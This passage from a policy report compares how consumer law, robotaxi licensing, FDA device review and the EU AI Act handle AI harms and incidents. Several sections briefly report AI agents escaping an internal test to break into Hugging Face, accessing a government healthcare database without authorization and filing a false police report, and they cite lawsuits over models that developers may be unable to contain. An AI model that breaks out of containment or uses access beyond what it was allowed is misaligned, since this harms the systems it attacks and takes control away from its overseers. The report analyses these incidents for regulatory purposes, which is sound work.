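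Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must either explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises or have an independent auditor check the figure, and it must warn customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses. The settlement made the company's marketing more honest but did not establish how often the software was wrong, which matters more to a patient.

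Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, a student lender, in July 2025. The state alleged that one of the company's models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by considering the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its models, keep written policies on them and report to the attorney general.

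These are close to the duties that Colorado enacted in 2024 and later repealed, but Massachusetts obtained them through existing consumer protection and fair lending law. The settlement covers only one lender, but it is good evidence that an attorney general's office can handle algorithmic discrimination when it decides to.

The next cases are much larger. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, the first state to do so. Eight more states sued on October 14, the same day as the FTC's demands. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also say OpenAI misled people about how well it tests for safety.

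OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, possibly after all the events in the complaints took place. The states doubt that this version is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections do not work as intended. A court may therefore spend years judging a product that has since changed several times.

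*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. A different, mostly Democratic group of 26 state and territorial attorneys general, led by New York's Letitia James, had written to congressional leaders on September 23. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they asked for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts in model safety, and a government-led incident response with public findings. They also wanted Congress to leave state oversight in place.

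The letter is useful evidence about the limits of consumer law because the people who wrote it enforce that law. They can issue subpoenas and go to court, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI a week later. Most of what they asked Congress for is work their own offices cannot do well, such as setting technical standards before anything goes wrong.

On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after the filing and would resume only with more safeguards, according to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Other pressures may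 explain the pause, since the FTC, other states and the public were asking about the same incidents.

### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

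The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny. Two concern research: recursive self-improvement, and trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The other three are deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe, models that break into other people's computers, and models that their developers may be unable to contain.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on incidents after the Hugging Face breach, including unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover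 a catastrophic AI incident.

Such statements make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous. One of the quotations, from OpenAI's Sam Altman, dates from 2015, before the company had built anything.

The companies had not filed a response by November 13, and no court had ruled. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful about suing to prevent an AI disaster. The nonprofits face at least four obstacles.

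The nonprofits first have to show that they have a right to sue. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, whereas California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI under the same law four days later, can act for the public. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023 in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement.

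They must also identify what makes the conduct unlawful or unfair. No California statute bans building superintelligence, and SB 53 assumes that frontier development will continue under disclosure rules. The companies can argue that the Legislature has already decided how to regulate them. The nonprofits can answer that a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't permit anyone to hack a government website.

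The complaint also calls the conduct a public nuisance. Environmental groups made similar claims against Exxon over plastic pollution, and a federal judge dismissed part of that case but let the rest continue (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). However, that case concerns pollution that already exists, while the worst harms in the AI complaint have not happened.

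The last obstacle is the remedy. A judge would have to define "more capable", check compliance inside five companies and decide when development could resume. California courts can decline to hear unfair competition claims that would require them to set complicated economic policy, and this looks like such a claim. Another lawsuit accuses several of the same developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, so judges could receive opposite requests.

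The suit is more likely to win a narrower order. Hacking has the clearest victims and the most evidence of the five practices. A judge who refused to halt frontier research could still order a company to isolate its tests properly.

### How far consumer law can go

In these cases, enforcers have used little more than two general tests to deal with facial recognition, fake reviews, hospital software, student loans and AI agents. They also had investigators and lawyers from the start.

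Even when an agency can start quickly, protection can take years. Rite Aid used its system for eight years before switching it off, and the FTC's order came more than three years later. Millions of teenagers were already using companion chatbots when the FTC asked its first questions about them. Investigators could act earlier if they looked for problems instead of waiting for them, but they would still need grounds to think a particular company had broken the law.

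Each settlement also leaves other companies unsure what the law requires of them. A supermarket that wants to use facial recognition can treat the Rite Aid order as advice, but the order doesn't bind it. The FTC can turn such lessons into a general rule, with penalties for a first violation. But its rule on fake reviews took 21 months, from November 2022 to August 2024, even though almost nobody defends the conduct it covers. A rule on chatbot safety would attract far more opposition, and the definition of a safe chatbot might change before the FTC finished.

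Technical capacity is probably the easiest weakness to fix. The FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023, but lawyers and economists still do most of the commission's work. They can establish what a company promised without much outside help. Testing whether an AI agent can escape from a sandbox requires technical experts, whom the FTC or a large state could hire or borrow.

More money and engineers would not give the FTC and state attorneys general the power to require proof of safety before a product is sold. Rite Aid put facial recognition into hundreds of pharmacies without asking anyone's permission, but it could not have sold a new prescription drug there without FDA approval.

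## Cruise robotaxis and the regulators that license products

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies before it can start business. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and oversees recalls, but doesn't license vehicles. All three agencies acted against Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on October 2, 2023.

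Less than two months earlier, the CPUC (2023) had allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge fares in San Francisco at any time of day. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

### What happened, and what Cruise told the regulators

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car that braked hard but ran over her before stopping. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software then mistook the crash for a side collision and tried to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023).

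Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the next day's main briefings, including some who gave them. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", so nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

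The agencies therefore learned different things at different times:

- San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the full video on October 3 and discussed the dragging with Cruise.
- NHTSA received the full video that day too, but Cruise's written reports of October 3 and October 11 left out the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report to NHTSA on November 3.
- The DMV says that the footage it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. It heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13.
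- The CPUC heard by telephone on October 3 that the car had stopped immediately. It asked for the video two days later and received it on October 19.

Cruise employees dispute the DMV's account, and a forensic review could not establish which video they had played. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead regulators, but it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. Its conclusion looks weaker since November 2024, when Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). State regulators had rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024).

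| Date | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of the permits for driverless testing and deployment, with no end date |
| November 7, 2023 | NHTSA | Recall of the software in 950 vehicles, filed by Cruise |
| June 20, 2024 | CPUC | Penalty of $112,500 |
| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order with a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
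| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Criminal fine of $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The CPUC's penalty was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had offered $75,000, and the CPUC asked why it should not pay the larger sum. Carrier Management (2024) called the penalty the maximum allowed, although the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) had also listed a provision with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence.

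Cruise paid just over $2.1 million to the state and federal governments, and $8 million to the woman, according to SFist. Losing its permits probably hurt the company much more. It paused its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension and later laid off many employees. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it also cited cost and growing competition.

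### Permits that an agency can withdraw

Cruise had separate DMV permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering driverless cars to the public. The DMV suspended the second and third, so Cruise could still test with a safety driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in effect in the meantime, and police could impound any car driven in violation of it. To get the permits back, Cruise had to convince the DMV that it had fixed the problems.

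Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. California's attorney general has to persuade a judge before he can change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas the DMV could stop Cruise immediately and leave the company to make the case for resuming. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. California officials now want a similar power to shut down dangerous frontier models.

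The suspension also applied to Cruise's CPUC permission to carry passengers without a driver, because that permission depended on the DMV permit. The commission didn't need to investigate the car's safety again. Legislators could link other agencies' powers in the same way, so that a finding by an agency with technical staff automatically triggers another agency's power.

Without that legal link, the agencies were slow to share what they knew, even though they were all asking the same company about a single crash on a public street. NHTSA and three city agencies had the full video, or had seen it, within a day of the crash, but the CPUC did not get it for another 16 days.

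### Mandatory crash reports

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has legally required the manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles that it names to report crashes. At the time of the Cruise crash, these companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to file an update on the tenth day.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, relaxed the reporting deadline to five days. The five-day deadline applies when someone dies or goes to hospital, when a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or when an air bag deploys. For driverless systems, it also applies when any vehicle in the crash has to be towed. Less serious crashes involving driverless systems go into a monthly report, generally if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000.

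The company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it, even if it knows of the crash only from unverified news reports. It doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault. This is a much better trigger than the one in SB 53, which requires a developer to judge whether its model's deception materially raised catastrophic risk. People are much more likely to disagree in good faith about that judgment than about whether a tow truck came. Hiding a crash is also risky, because the police, the hospital and the other driver may know about it.

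NHTSA publishes most of the information in these reports. A late, incomplete or false report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The reports can also start a larger investigation. In October 2023, NHTSA began investigating Cruise's cars for a defect after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, and Cruise filed its recall about three weeks later. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also agreed to meet with the agency and submit a report every 90 days, covering its mileage in each zip code, software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. Few agencies know this much about a frontier AI developer, though General Motors gave up on robotaxis less than halfway through the order's two-year term.

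Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the 2025 changes did not meaningfully address companies that report too little and ended some reporting. For example, a tow-away alone no longer triggers a report if the car has only driver assistance. The order expires in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### Recalls

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. Its main remedy is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency and fix the defect free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses.

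Cruise's recall was about as simple as a recall can be. The company identified the faulty part, the software that detects a collision and chooses the response, and counted 950 copies. It wrote an update that would have kept the car still on October 2. Cruise or General Motors owned every car, so Cruise had no customers to contact, and it promised to install the update before any car drove without a human again.

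Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a software fix has worked. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was effective. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully deployed.

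That doesn't prove the update was useless, because the incidents after that date cover a longer period and school districts may have been watching more closely. But a change in driving behaviour is harder to check than a replaced brake part, which a mechanic can inspect. Engineers can check it only by testing it in many situations, and city streets will produce situations they didn't test. NHTSA took almost a year to open its inquiry, and the cars stayed on the road in the meantime.

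California's DMV can act faster. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three cars had separately driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two recalls that cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

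The recall and the DMV's order work well together. The recall obliges Waymo to fix the software nationwide, and the order keeps its cars off California freeways until it has. The order is also narrower than the Cruise suspension, since Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets.

### New rules for driverless vehicles

New DMV rules let companies apply from April 2026 to test driverless heavy trucks on California's roads, which the state had not allowed before. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive approval (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, is suing the DMV over the rules. A permit system therefore doesn't prevent lawsuits, but this one came when the first trucks were only starting tests.

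California also adopted a rule that penalizes robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A sector regulator can write a rule this specific because it has watched the product in use. The federal Department of Transportation is planning national safety standards for automated vehicles (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*), but those will take longer.

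### Why the tools need a product and an operator

All of these tools depend on regulators knowing what the product is and who runs it. The DMV can withdraw a permit because a named company had to apply for it, and police can recognize a car driving without one. NHTSA can demand crash reports because it has a list of companies and a definition of a crash. A recall requires a count of the affected units and someone able to repair them all.

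Some AI models meet part of this test. A chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers has a known operator, which can change it for every user overnight, as Cruise could with its fleet. But once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies or even list who has one.

The harder part is defining a defect. A car clearly should not drive off with a person underneath it, but a general-purpose model has no single job. The same answer about drug doses could help a nurse or endanger a teenager, so a regulator would need to know who was using the model, and for what, before calling the answer a defect.

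### Approval before sale at the FDA

The FDA deals with this by asking a company to state what its product is for. Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker of an AI device then usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it, through one of three routes:

- Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, where the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
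- A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, in which the FDA decides what controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective.
- The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo route. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In the company's test on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, it correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. The FDA could weigh those error rates against the benefit of finding disease in people who might never see an eye specialist.

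510(k) clearance is often much less demanding. It may not require a new clinical trial, so there may be little evidence of how a cleared device affects patients. Doctors may also use the device in a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in the company's data.

AI makes this kind of review harder because developers want to keep retraining their software. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress allowed companies to skip that step for certain future changes if the FDA approves them in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the company lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the risks and benefits.

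Suppose the maker of an eye-screening tool wants it to work with a second brand of camera. Its plan could require a test on 1,000 new patients, with the software finding at least 87% of those who have the disease. If the retrained version finds 90%, the company can release it without another FDA review, update the instructions and keep the records. If it finds 84%, the company cannot release it under the plan. Detecting glaucoma as well would be a new use, so the company would need to make a new submission.

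The plan works because the maker and the FDA can agree beforehand on what counts as a good update. Such an agreement would be difficult for a general-purpose model. A new version may improve at thousands of tasks and get worse at a few that nobody thought to test, and its developer may discover some of its abilities only after release.

The focus on intended use also leaves a gap. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell software that diagnoses heart disease, but a general chatbot usually falls outside the FDA's rules if the company selling it tells users not to rely on it for medical advice. Patients may ask both products the same questions. Eight states are suing OpenAI partly over dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT, which the FDA never reviewed.

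### Are sector regulators enough?

Supporters of leaving AI to sector regulators argue that harm usually happens in a particular use, and that the regulator of that use knows most about it. A hospital's triage software might send a patient home during a heart attack. The FDA has doctors who can judge how many such errors are acceptable, given how often human nurses make them, and their judgment doesn't depend much on whether the software uses a small specialized model or a frontier one. An AI regulator would have to hire similar doctors or ask the FDA.

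Sector regulators can also put indirect pressure on a model's developer. If the company selling the triage software can't explain how the underlying model behaves, the FDA can withhold permission to sell it until the company can. The company will then have to get answers from the developer or buy a different model. This works best when the developer badly wants medical customers. A developer that earns most of its money from office software might prohibit medical use in its terms instead of providing answers.

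The argument is weaker when many products share one model. Suppose a developer updates its model and the new version agrees with users too readily. A triage tool starts accepting patients' wrong diagnoses of themselves, and a lending assistant accepts incomes applicants have made up. The FDA and a bank supervisor would each see a few strange cases and could act against the product they oversee. Neither would have an obvious reason to call the other, and neither could order the developer to reverse the update for everyone. The agencies could share incident reports, but after the Cruise crash, even agencies that knew about the same event took more than two weeks to see the same video.

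Some harm also begins before there is any product to regulate. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that no sector regulator had licensed or had authority over. If the models had broken into a bank, the bank's supervisor could have examined its defences but would normally have had no power over OpenAI. New York's financial regulator, which supervises banks, will soon oversee frontier developers too, but only because a new law gives it that power.

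Sector regulators could probably handle most injuries from AI, since most will come from products with a definable job, such as driving a car or reading a scan. They would not be enough for flaws that spread through many products or for accidents inside a developer, which may be rarer but could do more damage. Legislators could give every sector regulator power over the developers whose models reach its industry, but a developer might then receive a dozen conflicting orders about the same model.

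## The European Union's division of work among several authorities

The European Union's AI Act gives the developers of shared models a single supervisor, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. National authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on those models. Banking and product-safety regulators continue to supervise their own sectors, and bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents and tests. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but many of its duties for products don't apply until December 2027.

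### Who supervises what

The Act's main duties for products apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, including hiring, education and the justice system. Market surveillance authorities in each country enforce these duties by checking products on sale, and they can order companies to fix or withdraw them.

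The table is based on Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the Act with the changes EU legislators made in July 2026.

| What the company makes or uses | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group | AI Office, except in areas such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts |
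| AI in a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product | Usually the authority that already checks that product |
| High-risk AI that a bank uses in its financial services | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI for policing, border control or the courts | The data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
| Most other high-risk AI, including most hiring tools | A market surveillance authority that each country chooses |

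One bank's use of AI could involve three of these supervisors. The financial supervisor would check the software that scores loan applicants. A different national authority would check the bank's hiring tool, because hiring is not a financial service. If both products ran on the same general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise that model's developer.

The AI Office took on more supervision under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the EU published on July 24, 2026 and that took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). If OpenAI sold its own résumé screener in Europe, the AI Office alone would now supervise it under the Act. A national authority would supervise a start-up's screener built on the same OpenAI model. Two nearly identical products could therefore be treated differently, but the AI Office could at least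 examine OpenAI's product and model together.

### A discriminatory hiring tool

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 73, which requires companies to report serious incidents, was not postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

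A tool already on sale when the duties start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, which gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

Take a Dutch company that starts selling software for ranking résumés in January 2028. On March 1, an Austrian employer compares the results and finds that the software passes women at only 70% of the rate for men. If this breaks discrimination law, the case should go as follows:

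1. The employer tells the Dutch company, which the Act calls the provider.
2. The provider reports to the Austrian market surveillance authority, because the incident happened in Austria. It must do so as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its software was the cause, and by March 16 at the latest. The limit is two days if the infringement is widespread, which roughly means that it harms people in several countries.
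3. The Austrian authority informs the country's rights bodies, including its equality body, and the European Commission. It also has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.
4. Under Article 77, the equality body can ask the authority for documents that the provider keeps under the Act, such as its checks for bias. The authority has to get them from the provider if necessary.
5. If the documents don't settle whether the software broke the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organize a test. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely.
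6. If the authority finds that the software breaks the AI Act, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider does not, the authority can ban the software in Austria. Authorities in other countries then have to restrict it too, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months.

The compulsory notice in step 3 improves on California's SB 53, which has no such rule. The test in step 5 could help even more, because an equality body may know discrimination law very well but employ nobody who can test software.

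But the process starts only if the provider concludes that something illegal has happened. For a case like this, the Act defines a serious incident as an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. EU law, like American law, lets an employer justify some practices that disadvantage one group. A provider could honestly believe that its 70% ratio was justified and report nothing.

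The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the date the provider detected the incident and the date it realized it had to report it. A long gap between the two would give an authority good reason to ask questions. But the form doesn't help when a provider never realizes it has to report, because the provider won't submit one.

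Anyone can also start a case by complaining to a market surveillance authority, and a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the software played. She can't sue under the AI Act itself, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, but she can use other EU law if the employer violated her rights.

The Omnibus also made rights bodies more dependent on other authorities. The original Article 77 gave them a power to obtain documents and did not say they had to go through another authority. Their requests under the Act now go to the market surveillance authority, though they keep any power under other laws to ask a company directly. This spares companies some duplicate requests, but a slow authority can now delay an equality body that is ready to act. The civil society group ECNL's commentary *AI Omnibus* (2026) criticizes the law more broadly for rolling back rights protections,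 but acknowledges that negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous proposals.

Where a sector already has its own reporting rules, the AI Act requires extra reports only for incidents those rules don't cover. In finance, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, these are incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. The Act treats medical devices in a similar way. A scanner that misses tumours therefore stays with the regulators who have expertise in medical devices, while the AI Act covers one that works worse for one ethnic group.

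### A serious incident with a general-purpose model

Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, report to the AI Office. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American frontier laws.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55. Developers must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. They must also report possible corrective measures. The article sets no number of days. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, based on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and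 Google have signed the Code, but Meta has refused. The Commission treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, which should make companies a little more willing to file one. It is much weaker than a promise not to use the report against them.

Suppose an agent running on a model already on sale in Europe breaks into a Polish hospital's computers, and a patient dies because doctors cannot open her records. The developer would report the death to the AI Office and probably to a Polish authority, investigate the cause and suggest what to do about it. The AI Office could then ask for documents. If those were not enough, it could test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. If the tests raised a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU, the office could request safeguards.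 It could also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

This sequence suits an investigation better than an emergency. Polish officials would have to deal with the hospital themselves, and nothing obliges the AI Office to act quickly on the model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act explicitly requires a national authority to respond to a serious incident with a high-risk system, but leaves the response to a model incident to the Commission's discretion. The company that made a faulty hiring tool could therefore face an order sooner than the developer of a model that contributed to a death.

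### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

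The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on someone else's model.

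By October the AI Office was asking about specific incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in Dublin on October 14 that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the companies.

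Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the Commission's strongest power on September 11, when he said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face breach. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's experimental models escaped during an internal test. Lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore does not apply to such testing. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the models attacked another company. That argument is weak because the phrase refers to planned trials of a product outside the laboratory.

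The Commission has a stronger case for asking questions than for imposing a fine over the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell powerful models in Europe and must assess and reduce the risks of those models. A company that cannot contain an experimental model may have similar weaknesses in how it secures the models it sells. If the lawyers are right about the exclusion, though, the AI Act would miss the breach, as SB 53 did, in this case because the models were unreleased.

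The breach also showed how late the authorities can hear of an incident. OpenAI did notify authorities in the EU, but *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. He also called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the same article.

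### Uneven capacity

The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, just short of its goal of 140, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. They work in six units, some of which promote AI rather than police it. The unit for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is many more than the two positions California's governor proposed for SB 53, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

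Pay makes it hard to hire more. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for senior technical staff, in US dollars:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR, the evaluation nonprofit | $200,000–$340,000 |
| European offices of leading AI companies | $241,000–$422,000, and sometimes over $724,000 |

No public body could match the pay in the last row. The gap with the British institute is more worrying because it suggests that a government can choose to pay technical staff considerably more. The British institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, but it is unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power to test frontier models. The Omnibus's preamble says the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

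National authorities are less prepared. Member states had until August 2, 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 describes. The number has probably risen since, and some countries may have chosen authorities without notifying the Commission. In Germany, a September 2025 draft law proposed 100 full-time positions for the national body. The lack of national authorities was one of the reasons for delaying the high-risk duties by 16 months.

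The Act protects the budgets of rights bodies less than those of market surveillance authorities. Member states must give market surveillance authorities enough money and technically skilled staff, and must report to the Commission on those resources every two years. These requirements don't cover the rights bodies in Article 77, so the Act gives an equality body new rights to documents and tests but no money to use them. Separate EU directives from 2024 require countries to resource their equality bodies adequately, but let each government decide the amount. An equality body with one lawyer for technology cases could receive a 500-page file from a provider and have no practical way to check it.

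### Why agents strain the arrangement

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's division of work suits AI agents badly. The Act sorts products by their intended purpose, but people can give an agent tasks its maker never had in mind. For example, an agent that reviews leases could arguably become high-risk when someone uses it in a court case. Other kinds of AI were already difficult to sort. In a 2023 study they cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses. If an agent outside the high-risk group causes serious harm, Article 73 does not require anyone to report it.

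The next difficulty is finding the cause. The Dutch company might turn its résumé software into an agent that searches the internet for candidates, writes to them and arranges interviews. The agent would run on an American developer's model and find people through another firm's search tool. If it started skipping older candidates after the developer updated the model, the cause could be the update, the search tool, the Dutch company's instructions or some combination of them.

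The Austrian authority can examine the agent and demand the Dutch company's records. If it can't find out enough about the model, it has to ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to send whatever it considers relevant. The firm that made the search tool may have no direct duties under the Act, so the Dutch company would have to rely on its contract with that firm. Until the Dutch company tells the authorities, the Act forbids it to change its agent in ways that could hide the cause. That rule does not clearly bind the model's developer, which could have updated the model again before anyone tested the version that skipped older people.

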